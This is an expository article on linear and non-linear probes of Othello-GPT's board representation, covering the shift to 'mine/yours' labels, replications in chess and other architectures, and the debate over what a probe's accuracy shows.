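# Linear and Non-Linear Probes for Board State: Whether Networks Represent Features Linearly, and What Linearity Gives to Attribution and Modular Analysis

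## Othello, the network that learned it, and what a probe is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called an activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's activations and weights to work out how it computes its output. Many of them use probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word or the colour of a disc on a game board, from an activation alone. If a probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the activation carries information about that property.

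A linear probe only takes weighted sums of the numbers in the activation, while a non-linear probe does further computation. So we can ask whether a network has picked up a fact about its input, and also whether it stores that fact in a form that a single linear map can read. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks do store facts in this form. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some.

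If a fact lies along one fixed direction in the activation, a researcher can measure it with one multiplication, try to change it with one addition, and trace the measurement back to the parts of the network that produced it. Nanda argued in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that reverse-engineering networks would be far harder if they didn't store facts this way. His test case was a network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had trained, in *Emergent World Representations*, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

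### The game

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Every move must outflank an unbroken run of one or more opposing discs by enclosing it, along a row, column or diagonal, between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The discs in that run flip to the player's colour, and one move can flip runs along several lines. A player who cannot outflank anything forfeits the turn. Discs never change squares or leave the board, and the player with more discs at the end wins.

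In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the disc on D4 changes colour on each of the first two moves. Black opens on C4, and the white disc on D4 turns black because it now lies between C4 and the black disc on E4. White replies on C3, and D4 turns white again because it now lies diagonally between C3 and the white disc on E5.

Someone reconstructing the board from only the list of moves can easily work out which squares are empty, because each move is recorded as the square it fills, and a filled square stays filled. If each playable square has a counter that is 1 when the square appears in the list and 0 when it doesn't, the square's emptiness is 1 minus its counter. Li and colleagues point out that this is a linear function of the moves.

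Colour is much harder because the effect of a move depends on the other moves and their order. White's move to C3 flipped D4 only because D4 was black at that moment and E5 was white, and both depended on earlier moves. So no fixed set of weights, one per move, adds up to the colour of a square. A move can also flip discs at the far end of a line, and the same disc can flip repeatedly along different lines. Nanda thought the board position was much harder to compute than in chess.

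A programmer would handle this by keeping a board in memory and updating it after each move. The transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no such loop; it processes every position in the sequence in parallel through a fixed number of layers. The network that Li and colleagues trained has eight layers. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) note that a transformer that updated the board once per layer would need about 60, one for each move in the longest game.

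### Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues built on work by Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained language models on chess transcripts and found that the models mostly predicted legal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues did not look at how the models represented the position. Othello has simpler rules than chess, but its game tree is still far too large to memorise.

Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, is a GPT-style transformer with 8 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre four. (The version Nanda worked with has a 61st token, for a forfeited turn.) The tokens are bare indices, with A4 as token 4 and H6 as token 58. The input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours, that there are two players, or that discs flip. For each partial game, the network outputs a probability for every possible next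 move, and training raises the probability of the move that came next.

The main version trained on 20 million synthetic games in which each move was chosen at random from the legal ones, so there was no strategy to learn. Because every legal move is equally likely, the best prediction spreads probability evenly over the legal moves and puts almost none on illegal ones. The trained network comes close to that. In the games that Nanda examined, legal moves had log-probabilities (natural log) of around −2 and illegal moves around −11, which makes a legal move roughly 8,000 times as probable as an illegal one.

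Li and colleagues also trained a second version on championship games, from two online collections of 7,605 and 132,921 games, in which human experts were presumably trying to win. To score both versions, they took the single most probable move at each step of games outside the training set and counted how often it was illegal:

| Network | Illegal top predictions |
|---|---|
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.01% |
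| Trained on championship games | 5.17% |
| Untrained | 93.29% |

The championship version was trained on less than a hundredth as many games, and those games reflect strategy as well as the rules, so its higher error rate is hard to attribute to either difference alone.

These scores are only limited evidence that the network has an internal board. The network only has to rank a legal move first, and as Nanda and colleagues observe, empty squares become more likely to be legal moves as the board fills up. A mixture of simpler rules could plausibly get a decent score late in the game. However, an error rate of 0.01% over whole games rules out blind guessing.

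The network might still have memorised games. Li and colleagues tested this with a skewed training set. Black has four possible opening moves, which on their board are C5, D6, E3 and F4 (they label the squares differently from the official rules). They removed every game that opens on C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games. Its error rate was only 0.02% on test sequences that were not in its training data. Some board positions in the test games may have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network receives only moves, so a stored list of sequences could not have helped it.

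### The residual stream

To ask what the network holds internally, one needs to know where to look. At each position in the move list, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which in Othello-GPT has 512 numbers. It starts as a learned vector for the move at that position (the embedding). Each layer then updates it in two steps. First come the attention heads, which can bring in information from earlier positions, and then the MLP, a small two-layer network that works on each position separately. Leaving out normalisation, Nanda and colleagues write the update as

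$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h \mathrm{Att}_h(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to each other.

- Every head and MLP reads the stream through a matrix. A normalisation step comes first and rescales the vector, but for any given input most of that step amounts to one overall scaling factor, and the rest can merge into the matrix.
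- Every head and MLP writes to the stream by adding a vector to it. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and the stream at any point is the sum of everything written so far.

The network as a whole is not linear, because an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a non-linear function to the result. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that if a researcher adds a vector to the stream at one layer, the later layers receive a different input and produce different outputs, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that the final effect will be simple. Only experiments can show whether a feature behaves linearly in practice.

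### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "D4 is empty" or "D4 holds a black disc". Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly, as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour connected with it. The looser definition is more convenient for Othello because we can name a property first and then find out whether the network uses it.

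A direction is a fixed vector $v$ in activation space. To project an activation $x$ onto it, we multiply matching entries and add the products, which gives one number, $v \cdot x$. On the linear representation hypothesis, that number indicates how strongly the feature is present. The direction need not line up with any single entry of the residual stream, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the network's behavior.

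A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network stores more features than that by using directions that are not orthogonal, so the features interfere with one another. With three directions at 120° to each other in a plane, a feature of strength 1 along one of them produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two. Nanda counted two directions for each of the 64 squares, so the board alone would take up 128 of Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions and would not require superposition. But the network has other things to store, and he suspected that it uses superposition anyway. For large language models, Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis.

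A linear probe for one square computes

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx).$$

The matrix $W$ turns the 512 numbers of $x$ into three scores, for black, white and empty, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probe predicts the state with the highest score. Researchers fit $W$ on activations from games where they know the true board, without changing the network, and measure accuracy on held-out activations. The full board takes 64 such probes, one for each square.

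The geometry is easiest to see when activations have only two numbers, so that each input is a point on a plane. For a square that is either black or white, the probe compares $w_{\text{black}} \cdot x$ with $w_{\text{white}} \cdot x$, so its prediction depends only on the sign of $(w_{\text{black}} - w_{\text{white}}) \cdot x$. This expression is zero along a straight line through the origin, and the probe predicts black on one side of the line and white on the other. The vector $w_{\text{black}} - w_{\text{white}}$ is perpendicular to the line and is the probe's direction for "black rather than white". With 512 numbers, the boundary is a flat surface of 511 dimensions instead of a line, and the rest of the geometry is the same.

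A straight line cannot separate the two colours in some arrangements of points. Suppose the black points lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the white points at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that each colour occupies opposite corners of a square. Any linear score, with or without an added constant, has the same total over the two black points as over the two white points, so it cannot be positive for both black points and negative for both white ones.

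A non-linear probe can handle this case. The one that Li and colleagues used has two layers:

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x)).$$

Here $W_2$ produces intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and $W_1$ combines the results into the three scores. Four intermediate numbers are enough for the four corners, whose coordinates are $a$ and $b$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)$ add up to 2 at the black points and 0 at the white points, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ add up to 0 at the black points and 2 at the white points.

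But in this example the activation contained only $a$ and $b$, each perfectly readable by a linear map, and the probe itself computed whether their signs matched. So, as Nanda stressed, a two-layer probe can succeed for two reasons. The network may store the property in a non-linear form that its later layers can decode, or it may store simpler properties linearly, which the probe then combines.

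### Reading, editing and use

A feature such as the colour of D4 is linearly decodable if a linear probe can predict it accurately. It is linearly editable if a researcher can change it by adding a fixed vector to the activation, with the expected effect on the output. These properties are separate from each other and from whether the network uses the feature at all when it predicts a move.

The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* uses an analogy to explain the difference between information that can be read from a network and information the network uses. A crow follows a game of Othello and keeps seeds on a windowsill that match the position on the board. Anyone can read the position from the seeds, but that doesn't establish that the crow uses them. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow announces a move that is legal only in the new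 arrangement, which is evidence that it relies on them. The equivalent test for a network is an intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation partway through a run and observes what happens to the output.

The answers to the three questions can differ. A feature may be linearly decodable because it is a by-product of some other computation, even if no later layer depends on it. Conversely, MLPs are non-linear, so in principle they could use a feature that no linear probe can find. A direction that works well for reading a feature can also fail for editing it, if the direction only correlates with whatever the later layers respond to.

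At first, Othello-GPT seemed to use a representation of the board that linear probes could not decode well. Li and colleagues found that linear probes were poor at classifying squares as black, white or empty, but two-layer probes were good at it. When they altered the network's activations so that the two-layer probe decoded a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board. They concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

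## Why linear probes failed on black and white and worked on mine and yours

Li and colleagues trained a separate set of probes on the activations after each of Othello-GPT's eight layers, using 80% of the activations for fitting and the other 20% for testing. They did the same for the network trained on championship games and for one with random weights. The table gives the percentage of squares the probes got wrong after each layer.

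| Layer | Linear, random weights | Linear, championship games | Linear, synthetic games | Two-layer, random weights | Two-layer, championship games | Two-layer, synthetic games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
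| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

On the network trained on synthetic games, the linear probes' lowest error was 20.4%, after layer 3. That was only about 7 points better than with random weights at the same layer. Even a random network preserves some information about the moves, so its probes beat guessing. The two-layer probes got down to 1.7% error after layer 7.

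Training put something into the activations that the two-layer probes could use and the linear ones couldn't. When the network had random weights, the two-layer probes were still wrong on about 26% of squares, hardly better than the linear ones. The extra hidden layer was therefore not enough to compute the board from whatever a random network preserves, which counts against the idea that the two-layer probes did better simply because they are more powerful.

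The errors of the two kinds of probe also changed differently with depth. The two-layer probes improved through the first seven layers, as one would expect if the network works out the board gradually. The linear probes stopped improving after layer 3 and then got slightly worse. If the network had been building up a linear code for black and white, the linear probes should have kept improving too. Li and colleagues concluded from these results that the representation was non-linear.

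### What the two-layer probe might have found

A two-layer probe could succeed because the network represents the board non-linearly, or because the probe combines simpler linear features. Nanda expected the second explanation to be right. But he counted the editing experiments as moderate evidence for a non-linear representation, because the network had responded sensibly to edits made through the two-layer probe. A non-linear representation would have undermined many of his beliefs about how a network's computation corresponds to its weights and activations.

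Other researchers disagreed about it too. Nanda later learned that Chris Olah, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello paper, had discussed the question. As Nanda understood it, Olah had predicted on record that the probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg thought the network had learned a non-linear one. This account is second-hand and doesn't include which linear features Olah had in mind. But it suggests that the question was open and that at least one supporter of the linear representation hypothesis made a prediction before the result was known.

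### Neurons that alternated with the turn

Nanda got his clue from individual neurons in the network's MLPs. He took two games that differed only in their last move, which made one square legal in one game and illegal in the other. He then used activation patching, copying activations from one run into the other to see which ones carried the difference. This led him to a neuron in layer 5, and he looked at the positions where it was most active.

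Several neurons had an odd habit of firing on every other move, on the odd moves in some games and on the even moves in others. When Nanda multiplied the board by −1 on alternate moves, so that he was counting discs by owner instead of by colour, the layer 5 neuron made sense. It fired when one particular square held an opponent's disc and a neighbouring square held a disc of the player to move, whichever colours those were. A few other neurons also had clear patterns on the flipped board and not on the normal one. He wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". (He had already seen some attention heads that attended only to moves an even number of steps back, without realising why that mattered.)

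In hindsight, the relative labels are the natural ones because the network has to predict moves for Black and White in turn, whereas a person playing Othello keeps one colour for the whole game. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we label the discs "mine" and "yours", so a network that tracks these labels can apply one version of the rule at every move. If it tracked black and white, it would need two versions and a way to switch between them.

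### One direction with two meanings

Nanda first tested the idea by keeping the labels black, white and empty, but training one linear probe only on positions where Black was to move and another only on positions where White was. In the first set, black discs always belong to the player to move, and in the second, white discs do. Both probes read the residual stream after layer 6 and were nearly perfect.

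This alone would not have shown that the network tracks ownership, because probes trained on half the moves would have worked just as well if the network had stored black and white along a fixed direction. Comparing the two probes was more informative. When Nanda took the probe for Black's moves, swapped its outputs for black and white, and applied it to White's moves, it still did fairly well, though it was less accurate on the corners. The direction for "black rather than white" in one probe was also almost the exact negative of the same direction in the other. The two directions should be opposites if the network stores ownership, since "black" means "mine" on one set of moves and "yours" on the other, whereas a fixed code for colour should have made them match.

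Nanda did the core work in about 20 hours. He tested his probes on an easier task than Li and colleagues had, leaving out the first and last five moves of each game because the network behaved strangely there. On the first move, for instance, the residual stream vector is about 20 times as long as on any other move.

### How the turn hides a linear feature

We can now see why a linear probe fails on black and white even when ownership is perfectly linear. Take one filled square. Let $m = +1$ if the disc is mine (it belongs to the player to move) and $m = -1$ if it is yours. Let $s = +1$ if Black is to move and $s = -1$ if White is. The disc is black exactly when $ms = +1$:

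| Player to move | Owner of the disc | $s$ | $m$ | $ms$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose that the network stores ownership along a direction $u$ and the turn along another direction $w$. Ignoring everything else in the residual stream, the activation is

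$$x = mu + sw.$$

Any linear score of $x$ is then a weighted sum of $m$ and $s$, possibly plus a constant. Because the players take turns, each colour occupies opposite corners of a square when $m$ and $s$ are the coordinates. This is the arrangement from the previous section that no linear score can separate.

If the four cases are equally common, any weight that helps in some of them does as much harm in the others, so the best a linear probe can do under the usual training loss is to give black and white equal probability. After $t$ moves there are $4 + t$ discs on the board, which averages out at about 34 of the 64 squares over a game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc at random would get about 73% of squares right. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% for linear probes with absolute labels, so those probes probably picked up which squares were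 empty and very little about colour. This fits another result from the same work, in which a linear probe could tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the attention heads of the first layer.

A linear probe can read colour if we fix whose turn it is. With Black to move, $s$ is always +1, so the colour is $m$ and the probe can read it along $u$. With White to move, the colour is $-m$, so the probe has to read it along $-u$. Nanda found these two opposite directions. A probe trained on all moves at once has to fit both, and they cancel out.

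A two-layer probe doesn't need anyone to fix the turn for it. As long as $u$ and $w$ are not parallel, there is a vector $p$ with $p \cdot u = 1$ and $p \cdot w = 1$, so that $p \cdot x = m + s$. Two hidden units can then compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(m+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m-s),$$

which is 2 when the disc is black and 0 when it is white. With the other two units from the four-corner example, the probe can turn two linear features into a colour.

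Nanda speculated that the two-layer probe of Li and colleagues had learned to do this. His evidence was about the network's activations, and he hadn't looked inside the probe because that seemed like too much trouble. If he was right, reversing only the turn component $s$ in an activation should make the two-layer probe report a board with all the black and white discs exchanged. A transformer adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the sequence. To look for the turn direction, Nanda suggested subtracting the average of these vectors over odd places from the average over even places.

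### Accuracy by layer with relative labels

Nanda then took fuller measurements with Andrew Lee and with Wattenberg, who had reportedly predicted a non-linear code. They used the network weights Li and colleagues had released, and switched to relative labels so that a single linear probe could train on every move. The training set had 3.5 million games, but the probes converged after about 100,000 samples. They tested the probes on 1,000 held-out games. The table gives the percentage of squares each probe got right, with the layers as Nanda and colleagues label them.

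| Layer label | Linear, absolute labels | Two-layer, absolute labels | Linear, relative labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^0$ | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
| $x^1$ | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| $x^2$ | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| $x^3$ | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| $x^4$ | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| $x^5$ | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| $x^6$ | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| $x^7$ | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the same network and the same kind of probe, changing the labels raised the best accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. The linear probe with relative labels also beat the two-layer probe with absolute labels at every layer, although the two-layer probe is the more powerful classifier.

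The relative-label column is probably one layer further along than its labels indicate, so the 99.0% at $x^4$ probably belongs to the fifth layer. By the paper's own definitions, $x^0$ is the residual stream before the first layer, where it only holds information about the latest move. A linear probe could hardly get 90.9% of the board from that. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports 90.8% after the first layer of a similar network, and its figures for later layers are also within about 0.1 points of the relative-label column shifted by one layer. The two absolute-label columns seem to be labeled correctly, since the two-layer probe's 88.6% at $x^1$ is almost the same as the 88.7% that Li and colleagues found after layer 1.

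Once we line the columns up, the linear probe with relative labels is still ahead at every depth, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. The two-layer probe follows it closely from layer to layer. We would expect this if the two-layer probe was reading ownership and the turn and multiplying them, since it could then only be as good as its reading of ownership. But this is weak evidence, because any two decent probes would improve together if the network worked out the board gradually.

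The baselines also differ between the papers. For linear probes with absolute labels, Li and colleagues' best accuracy was 79.6%, against 75.0% for Nanda and colleagues. Both used the same network, so the gap must come from how they trained or tested the probes. The gap is much larger for a network with random weights, where linear probes got 71% to 73% of squares right in Li and colleagues' paper and only 34% to 37% in Nanda and colleagues'. Guessing the most common state of each square at each move gets 61.8%, according to Nanda and colleagues' figures, so a random-network probe that scores 35% has not learned those frequencies. Li and colleagues' random-network baseline is the fairer comparison. The relative-label probe beats it by about 27 points, rather than the more than 60 points it gains over Nanda and colleagues' baseline.

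The relative-label probe becomes somewhat less accurate towards the end of games. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. Since few squares flip on any one move, they scored the probe for flipped discs with F1, which balances false alarms against misses and runs from 0 to 100 here. The F1 score rose from 74.8 at $x^0$ to 97.1 at $x^5$.

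### Whether the choice of labels settles the matter

Li and colleagues' measurements still stand, because the colour of a disc, as black or white, is not linearly decodable in this network. Nanda and colleagues probed for a different feature, whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", and they present their result as adding to the earlier work, not contradicting it.

This should make us a little uneasy about the linear representation hypothesis. If researchers can try different labels until a linear probe works, and then call those labels the real features, it's hard to see what would count against the hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance or, because Newton's law uses the squared distance,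 a linear representation of the quantity the network needs. They concede that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder".

Some evidence for the relative labels in Othello doesn't depend on fitting a probe. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's, and so switch between odd and even positions with every move. Hazineh and colleagues found the same two types in a network they trained themselves. By their count, these heads made up nearly all of layers 3 and 4 and a majority of layers 1 and 2. This shows that the network separates the two players' moves relative to whose turn it is, starting in its first layer, though it doesn't show that every later computation uses ownership. Interventions also support the labels, because adding the relative directions to the residual stream changes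 the network's predicted moves in the expected way.

The network might also keep a second copy of the board elsewhere in the activation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested for this at the end of layer 5. It first trained a linear probe for each square on 50,000 games, which got 99.4% of squares right in 10,000 test games. It then deleted the part of every activation that lay along the probe's directions and trained a new linear probe on what was left. This removes two of the 512 dimensions for each square, because a three-way probe depends on only two independent directions (adding the same amount to all three scores changes nothing). The new probe got 33%, which the paper treats as chance.

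That makes a second linear copy of the board unlikely at that layer. However, the 33% is strangely low. The three states are far from equally common on most squares, so always guessing a square's most common state should do better. The score either weights the states equally or reflects a badly fitted probe. The retrained probe was also linear, so the experiment can't rule out an extra non-linear copy, but there is no particular reason to expect one now that the linear code explains the original results.

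Most later work on Othello-GPT starts from relative labels. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls them "egocentric" and takes the linear result as given. It points out that separate probes don't capture some of the board's structure, because square and colour are distinct concepts.

### Smaller networks, chess and other architectures

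The main replication in Othello, by Hazineh and colleagues, shows that the result isn't specific to one set of weights. In an eight-layer network they trained themselves, linear probes classified 74.9% to 75.8% of squares correctly with absolute labels. With relative labels, accuracy was 90.8% after layer 1, 98.3% after layer 4 and 99.5% from layer 6 on.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks, down to a single layer with one attention head. Even that one played legal moves about 95% of the time, and the larger ones mostly exceeded 99%. Linear probes were about equally accurate after the first layer in networks with one, four or eight layers, which puts the one-layer network at roughly 90%. But when they edited the board representation in the one-layer network, its predictions didn't follow the edit, whereas a four-layer network's did. So a probe with relative labels can score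 around 90% on a network that doesn't seem to use the board at all. For Othello-GPT, the informative part of the probe's accuracy is probably the rise from there to 99.5% in the later layers.

All of these networks learned from random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that the same linear techniques gave poor results on the Othello network trained on human games. He suspected that the human data set was too small. Chess has far more recorded games, so he trained two networks on 16 million of them, about 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello championship collections. The networks had 8 and 16 layers and predicted the text of a game one character at a time.

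Board state is harder to probe in chess than in Othello because each square has 13 possible states: empty, or one of six types of piece on either side. Karvonen's linear probes still classified 99.1% of squares correctly at layer 6 of the 8-layer network and 99.6% at layer 12 of the 16-layer one. On random networks they got about 75%, which is high partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. The probes on trained networks were also accurate for rare pieces. For the king, F1 scores (from 0 to 1) were above 0.98 in the trained networks and below 0.7 in the random ones.

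This is good evidence that networks trained on human games can also store a board linearly. It doesn't tell us whether they need relative labels. Karvonen adopted those labels from the Othello work without comparing them with absolute ones, and he trained one group of probes on White's moves and a separate group on Black's. Within each group, "mine" and "yours" are only new names for the two colours, so a network that stored black and white directly would have passed his test just as easily. To tell the two codes apart, one would have to compare the directions across the two groups, as Nanda did for Othello. (Nanda did later notice the same mine-and-yours convention in Haoxing Du's analysis of networks that play Go.)

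In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) covered a wider range of architectures by training seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They worried that probes can pick up spurious correlations, so they compared the models with one another instead of probing for the state of each square. For a pair of models, they fitted a linear map from the final-layer activations of one to those of the other. The cosine similarity between the mapped and actual activations ranged from 69% to 97%, where 100% means that the vectors point the same way.

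Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the probing results. I don't think it bears much on linearity, because a linear map could also align two models that stored the board in the same non-linear code. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games each, and the top prediction of those trained on synthetic games was still illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. Their similarity may have come more from the moves they had all received than from a complete internal board.

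## What a probe's accuracy does and does not show

A linear probe with relative labels reads 99.6% of squares correctly from Othello-GPT's activations. That accuracy alone doesn't show that the network computed the board. The list of moves determines the board, and the activations contain traces of the moves. A strong enough probe could therefore compute the board itself by applying the rules of Othello to those traces, and its accuracy would then mostly reflect the probe's own computation.

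Li and colleagues' two-layer probes did badly on a baseline network with random weights, which is partial evidence that the probes were not computing the board themselves. But training might only lead a network to store the moves in a form from which a probe can compute the board more easily than it can with random weights. The probe would then score higher even if the network had never computed the board.

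### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a score a probe could earn on its own. They worked with language, where a common test is to predict the part of speech of each word from its activation, out of 45 categories. For their control task, they drew a random category for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They defined

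$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The table gives their results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

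The large two-layer probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task, predicting part of speech, but by 21.6 points at memorising random labels. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably help. The linear probe also got 71% of the random labels right, so even a linear probe can memorise a lot.

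Accuracy and selectivity can favor different layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe uses it to predict the part of speech. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the more general problem that a probe for one feature may be relying on another that correlates with it. It proposes reversing the prediction, so that the activation is reconstructed from a set of features.

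None of this rules out non-linear probes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. A two-layer probe got 92.3% right, and the closest equivalent of a linear probe got 89.0%. They concluded that the simpler probe couldn't access some information about sentence structure, and that a carefully restrained non-linear probe might be better for this task.

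Using control tasks also means assuming that all the accuracy on random labels comes from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because the labels depend on the word, and an activation that makes the word easy to recognise also makes the labels easy to learn. The paper's probe, a language model with a learned prompt, scored 74.5% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

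It isn't obvious how to build a good control task for Othello. The closest equivalent would give each square a random label for each possible latest move. But there are only 60 moves, and a linear probe with 512 inputs could probably memorise 60 labels per square. The probe would then look unselective whatever the network had computed.

A recent variant of this control might work better. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that a probe trained on them can learn only the effect of position. The real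 probes beat these controls in all 50 main comparisons. Their AUROC, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

Position in the sequence also matters in Othello, because the board fills up as the game goes on. Shuffling boards among games at the same move number would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from how full the board is.

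### The moves already contain the board

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For Othello, let $B$ be the state of a square, $M$ the list of moves so far and $X$ an activation. The information that the activation holds about the square is

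$$I(B;X) = H(B) - H(B \mid X),$$

where $H(B)$ is our uncertainty about the square before we look at the activation and $H(B \mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. The network computes $X$ from $M$, and processing can lose information about $B$ but can't add any, so $I(B;X) \le I(B;M)$. If every list of moves also produces a different activation, someone could in principle recover the moves from the activation, and nothing is lost. Since the moves fix the board exactly,

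$$I(B;X) = I(B;M) = H(B).$$

After the first layer, two different games are very unlikely to produce exactly the same 512 numbers, if we ignore rounding, so the activation $X$ holds all the information about the board. The same is true of a network with random weights, as long as its activations also differ between different lists of moves. The argument doesn't apply before the first layer, where $X$ depends only on the latest move.

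On this view, every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best bound. Pimentel and colleagues call it a false dichotomy to ask whether the network encodes a property or the probe has learned the task. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, because people who know a language have memorised many words.

One set of experiments compared BERT, a language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fixed vectors for each word. Probes extracted more information about part of speech from BERT in only five of eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the fixed vectors. This was hard to apply in practice because, with limited training data, the probes sometimes extracted less from BERT.

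Pimentel and colleagues concluded that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the network. For Othello, we would learn only the rules of the game. They recommended that researchers instead study how easily a probe can extract a property, but admitted they had no good definition of ease.

In the Othello results, the linear probe reaches 75% accuracy with absolute labels and 99.6% with relative labels, although the activations hold the same information in both cases. The accuracies differ because the absolute labels take more computation to extract.

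### Linear probes as a measure of ease

It makes sense to use linear probes as the measure because each neuron in a transformer's MLPs, like a linear probe, starts with a weighted sum of the residual stream. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) notes that a layer of neurons is, in this respect, a set of linear probes. If a linear probe can read a feature, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it directly.

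The same paper distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly. The three directions at 120° in the first section show the difference. If all three features are present with equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the activation when none of them is present. No probe, linear or non-linear, could tell these two cases apart, even though the network stores each feature as a direction.

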